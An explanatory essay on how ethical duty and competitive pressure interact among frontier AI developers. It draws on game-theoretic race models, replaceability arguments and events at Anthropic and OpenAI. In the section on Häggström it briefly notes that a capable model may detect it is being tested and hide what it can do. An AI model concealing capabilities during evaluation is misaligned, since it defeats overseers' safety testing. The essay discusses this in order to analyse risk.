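# How Ethical Commitments and Competitive Incentives Interact in AI Development

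## Duty, competition and the four ways they can relate

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Nearly all of them say they have a duty to make their systems safe, and they also compete for customers, staff, money and political favour. People in AI governance, the study of who should control AI development and how, have long disputed how compatible this duty is with competition. Frontier developers face the question in ordinary business decisions.

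### One decision about one model

Suppose such a company is about to release a new model. Late tests suggest that the model could help a person with little training break into hospital computers, but the results are unclear. Another month of work would be enough to find out and fix any fault, but a rival plans to launch a comparable model in a month.

The company's leaders may have an ethical commitment, meaning a stated or felt obligation to act in a certain way because it is right, even if it leaves them worse off. That obligation is a reason to wait, since the patients never agreed to bear the risk. The leaders also face a competitive incentive, meaning a gain from being ahead of rivals, or a loss from being behind, that pushes a choice one way. Here it pushes them to launch, because customers who sign up with the first good product tend to stay.

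Invented figures can illustrate the clash. Suppose launching now wins the company $200 million of business that would otherwise go to its rival, but the fault carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. Suppose also that courts could extract at most $5 billion from the company before it went bankrupt. The expected harm (the size of the harm times its chance) is $500 million, but the company's expected share is only $50 million, so it can expect to gain $150 million by launching. The other $450 million of expected harm is an externality, the part of the harm from one actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of its own calculation.

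Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a gap of this kind when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. That complaint is a bit unfair, since a prospectus exists to tell buyers of shares what they stand to lose. But it does identify the externality, because most of the people who would bear the damage own no shares.

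Now give the rival the same choice, and a model with the same fault.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait a month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A launches, B waits | +$150m | −$200m | $450m |
| Both launch now | −$50m | −$50m | $900m |

Whatever B does, A does better by launching. If B waits, A gains $150 million instead of nothing; if B launches, A loses $50 million instead of $200 million. The same is true for B, so both launch, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. In a collective action problem like this one, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back.

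*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, applies this idea to AI companies. It describes how a race to the bottom starts. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which lowers the others' expected place in the race, so they cut theirs too. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but every system is riskier than its maker wanted.

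None of this is inevitable. If launching early is worth only $40 million in the invented example, A waits whatever B does, because the expected liability is $50 million. Askell and colleagues grant that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, and that companies have less reason to cut safety where being first is worth little. A also waits if courts could make it pay for the whole $500 million of expected harm. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

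Customers can also change the incentives. If hospitals pay extra for the better-tested model, waiting may be the profitable choice, and B then has a reason to test even more than A did. That would be a race to the top, in which competitors raise their safety practices because staff, customers or the public favour whoever is safer. Anthropic's leaders have used this idea to justify their own company. But customers can only drive such a race if they can tell which model is safer. Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to have very limited information about this, and they point out that watching which products fail is a poor way to find out when a failure could be irreversible.

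### Conflict, alignment, substitution and disguise

Real decisions rarely come with figures attached, so it helps to have names for the ways in which duty and interest can relate.

When duty and competition conflict, a company loses competitive position by acting safely. Anthropic faced such a conflict in early 2026, when it refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, a phrase broad enough to include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, as Nolan recounts. That same month, Anthropic gave way to competition on a different commitment, removing the only line in its safety policy that could have blocked a release. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense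 "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Sometimes the safe course also wins business or staff, and then duty and interest are in alignment. (AI researchers also use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intend.) An employee named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, so the reputation helped the company recruit. On leaving, Coxon described a conflict between duty and interest, calling the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

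In substitution, a voluntary commitment, meaning a company's public promise that no law enforces, takes the place of a law. The commitment may be a decent stopgap, or it may be a way to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. In both cases the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February. Some companies have asked for a law instead. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. Their explanation is that a company may lose money on safeguards against misuse if nobody can hold it liable for the harm.

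The last of the four relations is disguise, in which a company presents its interest as ethics. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, reads Anthropic's record on regulation in roughly this way, because the company opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, in July 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53. The State of AI makes a related point, that warning of the technology's dangers while building it faster has been commercially useful. Neither observation proves insincerity, since a company can honestly think a bill is badly drafted, and a true warning can also help sell a product. As long as safety is profitable, alignment and disguise look identical from outside. The difference shows when safety stops being profitable, so a promise that a company kept after it became expensive is much better evidence of sincerity than a published statement of principles.

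One act can also fit several of these descriptions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is unilateral restraint, in which one actor slows down, withholds or refuses without a promise that rivals will do the same. The pause presumably reduces sales, but it may also reassure cautious customers, and a cynic could point out that the company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier.

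### The field in December 2026

Three American companies have dominated the frontier of AI: Anthropic, OpenAI with ChatGPT, and Google with Gemini. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks OpenAI is now dropping out of contention for lack of capital. This is a financial commentator's forecast and may well be wrong. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, have weaker market positions. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent. DeepSeek's R1 model caused near-panic among American investors in January 2025. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, argues that rivalry with China makes American politicians reluctant to restrain American companies.

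A real month's delay could put far more at risk than the $200 million in the invented example. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and the sale plus a private placement raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore took in about $185 million a day, so $200 million is little more than one day's revenue.

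Developers have also committed to spending that only continued growth can pay for. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, so the commitments would equal fewer years of revenue if growth continues. The company warned investors that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster, and that AI could advance faster than the company's ability to put adequate safety measures in place. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow the growth of AI capabilities, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their successors.

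### How three safety-minded founders' projects became three competitors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It raised £2 million in early funding, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. The sale came with an ethics board that was to oversee the use of the technology. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on the board and what it discussed. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and was internal. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it restrained anything. DeepMind is now Google's main AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini.

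Worry about Google helped produce OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. By June Altman was proposing a project with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November, according to an email OpenAI later published, the plan was for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In December OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges.

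OpenAI's non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported from OpenAI's own account, while Musk was writing that the effort "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and sought investors. Musk left, sued over the change of mission, and lost before a jury in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). By then he had started a rival, xAI. Hagy (2023) noted at its launch that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that each was racing the other to build it for that reason.

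Anthropic was founded the same way in 2021, by researchers who had left OpenAI after disagreements over governance and AI safety. The document that sets out how Claude should behave describes building a dangerous technology as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The founders also wrote this tension into the company's legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each of these.

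Altman in 2015 and Anthropic's founders later relied on a form of the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing to do something is pointless, or even mistaken, if someone else would do it anyway. The argument has some merit. If Google was going to build advanced AI regardless, a more careful rival might have improved matters. But each new company also strengthened the argument's premise for the next one by adding another developer that would continue if the others stopped. We can't know how the decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic, so whether their safety work outweighs the extra competition is still an open question.

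People who accept this history draw four different conclusions from it. Some hold that safety is a duty whatever rivals do. Others think competition will defeat good intentions unless a common rule binds all competitors at once. A third, more hopeful group believes that competition itself can reward safety, and a fourth sees winning the race as a moral duty because someone worse might win it otherwise. The groups disagree about how much speed and risk competition adds, and whether companies keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. They also disagree about whether customers, staff and investors reward safety, what governments do when safety conflicts with national advantage, and whether rivals can slow down together.

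## The view that safety is a duty whatever rivals do

In the invented hospital case, developer A earns more by launching, whether or not B launches. People who think safety is a strict duty can accept this and still say that A must wait. A's launch would expose patients to a 1% chance of disaster, and B's plan to expose them to the same danger does not reduce what A owes them. Most people already think this way about ordinary risks. They would not excuse a trucking firm for sending out drivers who haven't slept just because its competitors do it too.

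### How much risk a company may impose

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

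Häggström then compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 had to decide whether OpenAI would release GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman had an even stronger obligation to hold back than the driver did. A useful model does far more good than saving five minutes, but a catastrophic failure could kill eight billion people instead of four, nobody can calculate the odds, and the driver at least asked permission.

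Nobody can bring risk down to zero, so some level of risk must be tolerable. Even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, and that is no reason to stay indoors. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory. He also leaves future generations out of his argument, although counting them would raise the expected toll to 10 billion even on a conservative estimate. He thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough.

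The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, reasoning that humanity faces other dangers and AI might save it from some of them. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. To readers who may think that estimate too high, he answers that the burden of proof falls on developers, who should show that the risk is small before they release anything.

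A 2% risk per release also adds up quickly. If Altman may take that risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and so may the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives drops below one half at the 35th release. That assumption is doubtful, since a run of harmless releases is some evidence about the next one. But whatever the right tolerance is, it has to cover all developers together, and in a competitive field each is likely to act as if the whole tolerance were its own.

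None of the world's eight billion people has agreed to this risk. In medicine, a patient must consent to a risky treatment, but Häggström doubts that the same rule can work for large engineering projects. If every person had a veto, such projects would stop, and if a majority can overrule an individual, that individual has not given informed consent. He settles for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw no such elections in 2025.

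On this view, a chief executive may release a finished model only with good evidence that the risk is small, and Häggström argues that current safety tests can't supply that evidence. Testers can try only a small part of what users will do with a model. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. And staff have to run the model to test it, so they face some of the danger before anyone has ruled it out. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to go on building ever more powerful systems in this way.

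Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't settle whether the decision to release it was right. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report still called for more work on the question. Later research showed that ignition was impossible, but the people who ordered the test did not know that.

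The argument has force only for people who think the danger is real. Many serious researchers put the chance of extinction well below 10%, and some put it at effectively zero, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The leaders of the frontier developers can't easily dismiss the danger, because Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%.

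### "Someone else will do it"

Developers who accept the danger usually answer that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Häggström says this explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it, and compares them to players who always defect in a game that rewards cooperation. The comparison is fair but doesn't refute their argument, because a player who knows that the others will defect gains nothing by cooperating.

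The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better without such research, and points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. In premises and conclusion, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes the overall outcome worse.
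2. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing with the same result.
3. So my doing it does not make the outcome worse.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

AI developers tend to rely on a stronger second premise, that whoever replaced them would be less careful. If that is true, refusing makes the outcome worse, and the careful person ought to take the job.

Glover found the argument that someone else will do it anyway hard to take seriously and also hard to fault. A hired killer could use it, and so could the supervisor of a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, because somebody is always willing to do the work. The common reply, "What if everyone did that?", doesn't help much. If the act is described as one that a waiting replacement would otherwise do, the reply leads to the same conclusion as before. Leaving out the replacement can lead to disastrous conclusions, such as that one nuclear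 power should disarm alone while the others keep their weapons.

He replies that refusing usually does make a difference, through side effects that the argument leaves out. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for useful research that the other applicant might never have done. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to go slowly and limit the damage has to keep up a deception for years, and may become dishonest in the rest of life too.

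Glover admits that side effects won't always decide the question. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offers may have a good case for taking the job, at least to a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results. A senior AI researcher is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of other offers and colleagues who pay attention.

Some people make the more modest excuse that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later but feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for their share of it, even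 if that share is too small to notice.

Although extinction either happens or doesn't, each person can add a little to its probability. If the work of a hundred people raises the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, each person's equal share is a tenth of a point, or eight million expected deaths. This answers the objection that one person's part is too small to matter. It doesn't answer the objection that someone else would do the same work anyway, because a villager is no better off when one bandit stays at home if another bandit takes the villager's bean instead.

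Critics who appeal to integrity reject the first premise. Bernard Williams imagined a man, Jim, who finds a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the others go. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, compares Jim to the weapons scientist, since the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which a purely consequentialist morality leaves out. He still thought Jim should probably shoot, but Jim would then have killed someone, and the replaceability argument gives no weight to that killing.

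A related charge is complicity. A lookout who joins a burglary shares the blame for it, even if others had volunteered. By the same standard, a researcher who knowingly helps build something that endangers everyone takes part in the wrong, even if someone else would have taken the job. That seems right about blame, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because a lookout who joined to persuade the gang not to carry guns might also deserve some credit.

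### When a careful developer should join

Suppose three developers each have a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe over the next decade, or 12% in all. (Adding the chances slightly overstates the total.) A careful fourth developer is thinking of joining them. Its systems would add a 1% chance, but its example would lead the other three to improve, cutting their combined risk from 12% to 9%, so the total would fall to 10%.

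But a fourth competitor also speeds up the whole field, which leaves everyone less time for safety research. If the extra speed raises every developer's risk by a tenth, the total risk is 11%, and the careful developer still makes the world safer by joining. If it raises every developer's risk by three tenths, the total is 13%, and joining makes the world more dangerous.

In general, let R be the rivals' combined risk, g the fraction by which the newcomer reduces it, r the newcomer's own risk, and s the fraction by which extra speed raises all of these risks. Joining lowers the total when

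(R × (1 − g) + r) × (1 + s) < R

| Rivals' risk falls by | Speed raises all risks by | Total risk if the developer joins | Change from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 11% | 1 point lower |
| 25% | 30% | 13% | 1 point higher |
| 10% | 10% | 13% | 1 point higher |

Whether joining helps depends heavily on the newcomer's influence. If the rivals become a quarter safer, joining helps as long as speed adds less than 20% to the risks, but if they become only a tenth safer, speed must add less than 2%.

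The case for joining is much stronger if the newcomer replaces a rival instead of becoming an additional competitor. Two improved rivals at 3% risk each, plus the newcomer at 1%, make 7%, so speed would have to raise the risks by more than 71% to cancel the gain. People who say "someone else will do it" are describing this situation, in which a rival would fill the newcomer's place if it stayed out. But OpenAI and then Anthropic each entered the field without replacing a competitor.

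Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month to spend on safety research. In 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), former employee Jacob Coxon blames Anthropic for provoking much of the recent race to build AI that improves itself, and says the pressure led OpenAI to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. Coxon worked at both companies, so his account is informed, but it doesn't show how much sooner anything happened.

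A strict duty view may forbid joining even in the favourable first row of the table, where the newcomer would impose a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, or 88 million expected deaths, through its own systems. On this view, each developer has a duty not to impose grave risks itself, even to reduce the risks that others impose.

This is also where the strict view looks weakest. In Jim's case, Jim kills one villager to save the others, whereas in the first row the newcomer's plan lowers every person's chance of dying from 12% to 11%, so everyone would have reason to agree to it. A defender of the strict view can reply that nobody has asked them, and that they would be relying on figures from the company that wants to join.

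### What the view asks of people, companies and states

A researcher who accepts the duty view should refuse to do work that adds to the danger, and resign if the job consists of such work. Coxon, who was drawn to Anthropic by its safety reputation, resigned on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

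Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake. People at Anthropic have, in his view, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He argued that anyone who tries to solve AI safety at top speed needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available.

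That last argument is about consequences, since Coxon thinks better options exist. He was hopeful about agreements between American developers, and thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. A week later, in the exchange that 凤凰网科技 reported, he took a stricter position, saying that Anthropic's leaders were wrong to justify their part in the race by its consequences, and that if a race is inevitable, one should stay out of it. This position doesn't depend on any forecast, so it would hold even if his optimism about agreements proved wrong.

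Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been there for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had some financial interest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence of his sincerity, but not of any particular wrongdoing.

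In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) describes Coxon's posts as a call for other employees to follow him. Coxon's wording was a little milder. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions", which people can also do while keeping their jobs, and some did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and thinks it is trying its best.

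For a company, the duty means withholding a finished model until there is good evidence that the risk is small. If a model is dangerous enough to harm the people who test it, Häggström would require the company to stop building such models, not just keep them off the market. A pause on general releases like Anthropic's in November 2026 meets only part of that demand.

The duty is hardest to apply to a state. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary, but a government that stops alone may expose citizens it has a duty to protect to a rival power. Glover's example of a country that disarms alone illustrates this risk, and many American officials would add that an authoritarian lead in AI would be worse than an American one. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American leaders to destroy the world. That is a good reason to expect them to negotiate, but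 a weaker reason to expect them to stop first or to stop because someone else has.

### Do clean hands leave the world worse off?

Critics of the duty view think it protects the conscience of the person who refuses but leaves everyone else worse off. If all the employees who share Coxon's fears resign, people who worry less will train the next models. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei still carried on building. His reason, in remarks to CNN quoted by 凤凰网科技, is that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will end up in control of the technology, which also makes disaster more likely. In the favourable row of the table, a careful developer that stays out raises the risk from 11% to 12%, which adds 80 million expected deaths.

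Staying out would be hard to defend if the developer knew those figures to be true, but the best reply is that no developer knows them. The estimate comes from people who stand to gain wealth, influence and interesting work if it favours joining, and a modest change in one number can reverse the answer. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all decided to join. Each group may have judged honestly, yet together they produced the race that each had hoped to make safer. A firm rule against joining such races may work better than case-by-case judgement, for the same reason that judges don't hear cases involving companies in which they own shares.

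Glover's paper raises a related difficulty. According to the Pomona College notes, he considers whether people would behave worse if they generally believed that harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, because they would use this belief to excuse almost anything. If so, a consequentialist might have to keep the theory secret. It is too late for that in AI, since developers have publicly given this justification for a decade.

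Refusing can also have effects that the critics leave out. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence" help to create a climate in which social pressure is weaker. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders soon said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that within about a week Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needs to slow down. Coxon's leaving probably made some difference, but other events may have too. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computer systems that summer, and more than a thousand AI company employees had already signed a letter asking for tools to slow development down.

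Most people who resign will not reach 100 million readers, and some will be replaced by someone less careful. Anyone who holds the duty view has to accept this drawback, though it is smaller because people who leave can still do safety research elsewhere, advise governments or campaign. But even a well-publicised refusal leaves every rival free to continue. Häggström thinks the companies should stop but doubts that telling them so will be enough, so he asks for strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards.

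## The view that competition defeats good intentions unless rules bind everyone

Häggström wants regulation because he doubts that companies will do their duty without it. Others expect companies to cut safety even when their leaders sincerely care about it, so they think good character can't replace a rule that binds everyone. They argue that a developer that spends an extra month on testing loses customers and researchers to one that doesn't. If it does this often enough, it falls behind the frontier, and the developers that were willing to hurry take the lead.

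Events in early 2026 fit this account fairly well. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic rejected the government's terms for using its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, so the military still had a frontier model. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

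Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that an all-out race looks absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Such statements can be convenient, since executives who blame the race don't have to defend their own companies' decisions. But the argument that competition defeats good intentions would hold even if every such statement were sincere.

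### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first mathematical version of the argument. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

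A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The highest capability a team can have is μ, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting corners on safety does little to help a team win.

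Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But with n teams, this one had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

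s = μ / (e × n)

and if μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. If the enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety. If there are five fully hostile teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80%. None of these teams wants a disaster, and each is making its best reply to the others.

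The oddest result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
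| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. If the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, so winning would be worth only 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would undercut it. Knowledge of capabilities also lets a team that is far ahead be very careful, but this never makes up for the extra risks teams take in other cases.

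In its revised safety policy of early 2026, Anthropic promised to delay a potentially catastrophic AI model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", Axios reports. This commitment resembles the behavior of the theoretical model's leader, whose care depends on the size of its lead and vanishes when rivals draw level.

The percentages in the table aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ or e. The race in the model also has a single finish line, and the losers' systems do no harm, whereas real developers release new models every few months. The directions of the effects are more useful. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and encouraging teams to merge. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a less capable team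 that takes risks is then less likely to beat many rivals. They are less sure about secrecy, since teams that hide their progress may also find it harder to trust one another.

### Two companies and two kinds of game

The invented hospital case shows what good intentions can and can't do. As before, launching first takes $200 million of business from the rival, any launch costs $50 million in expected damages, and the expected harm is $500 million. Suppose now that hackers need only one faulty model, so a second launch adds no harm, and that the leaders of both companies care about patients, counting each dollar of harm to patients as a 20-cent loss to the company. Once either model is out, each company's leaders count a $100 million loss on top of the business result.

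| $ million | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −300, B: +50 |
| **A launches** | A: +50, B: −300 | A: −150, B: −150 |

If B waits, A gains $50 million by launching. If B launches, A loses $150 million by launching too, but $300 million by waiting. So A launches in both cases, and so does B, though both would have been better off waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' concern for patients makes the outcome feel worse to them, a loss of $150 million each instead of $50 million, but both still launch.

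Now let the leaders care twice as much, at 40 cents per dollar of harm.

| $ million | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −400, B: −50 |
| **A launches** | A: −50, B: −400 | A: −250, B: −250 |

A is now $50 million worse off if it launches while B waits, so it would rather wait too. But if B launches, A still does better by launching, because the patients are already in danger and waiting would only lose A business. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. As *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains, players in a stag hunt defect only out of fear that the other will, while in the prisoner's dilemma they also defect out of greed.

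Promises and trust can therefore solve the second game but not the first. If B promises to wait and A believes it, A's best reply in the first game is to launch and take the $50 million. In the second game, A's best reply is to wait, as long as A is more than 75% confident that B will wait too.

B can't easily give A that confidence with a promise alone, because B benefits if A waits and so would promise to wait whether or not it meant to. A needs better evidence, for example from outside assessors who can see B's launch plans. Confidence is also harder to reach with more competitors. If each rival is 90% likely to wait, A can be 81% sure that two rivals will both wait but only 73% sure that three will, which is no longer enough.

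Even leaders who gave the patients' losses the same weight as their own would launch if they thought B was less than 30% likely to wait. This is the strongest reason to doubt that virtue is enough. A leader who holds the strict duty view would wait anyway, but the company's safety would then depend on having such a leader in charge and on investors not replacing them.

A common rule can solve both games. A $100 million fine for launching before the tests are finished would turn the first into an assurance game. A fine above $150 million would make waiting the better choice for A whatever B did. If both companies waited, neither would pay the fine.

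Sources disagree about which game the real developers are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the pessimistic answer in its headline. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, for states, racing to superintelligence is a problem of trust, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that which game states are in depends partly on how harmful they think a loss of control would be.

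### Why markets, courts and regulators fall short

Askell and colleagues begin by observing that companies in most industries have selfish reasons to be careful. Customers who know a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere, and an accident can damage a company's reputation. Courts can make the company compensate the people it hurts, and regulators can fine it or ban the product. Each pressure lowers the payoff from launching a faulty model, so a strong enough combination would end the dilemma even without ethical commitments.

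They expect all of these pressures to be weaker in AI. A developer may know little more than its customers about a model's safety, because researchers still don't fully understand how models reach their decisions. The developer can therefore be overconfident and underinvest in safety without meaning to.

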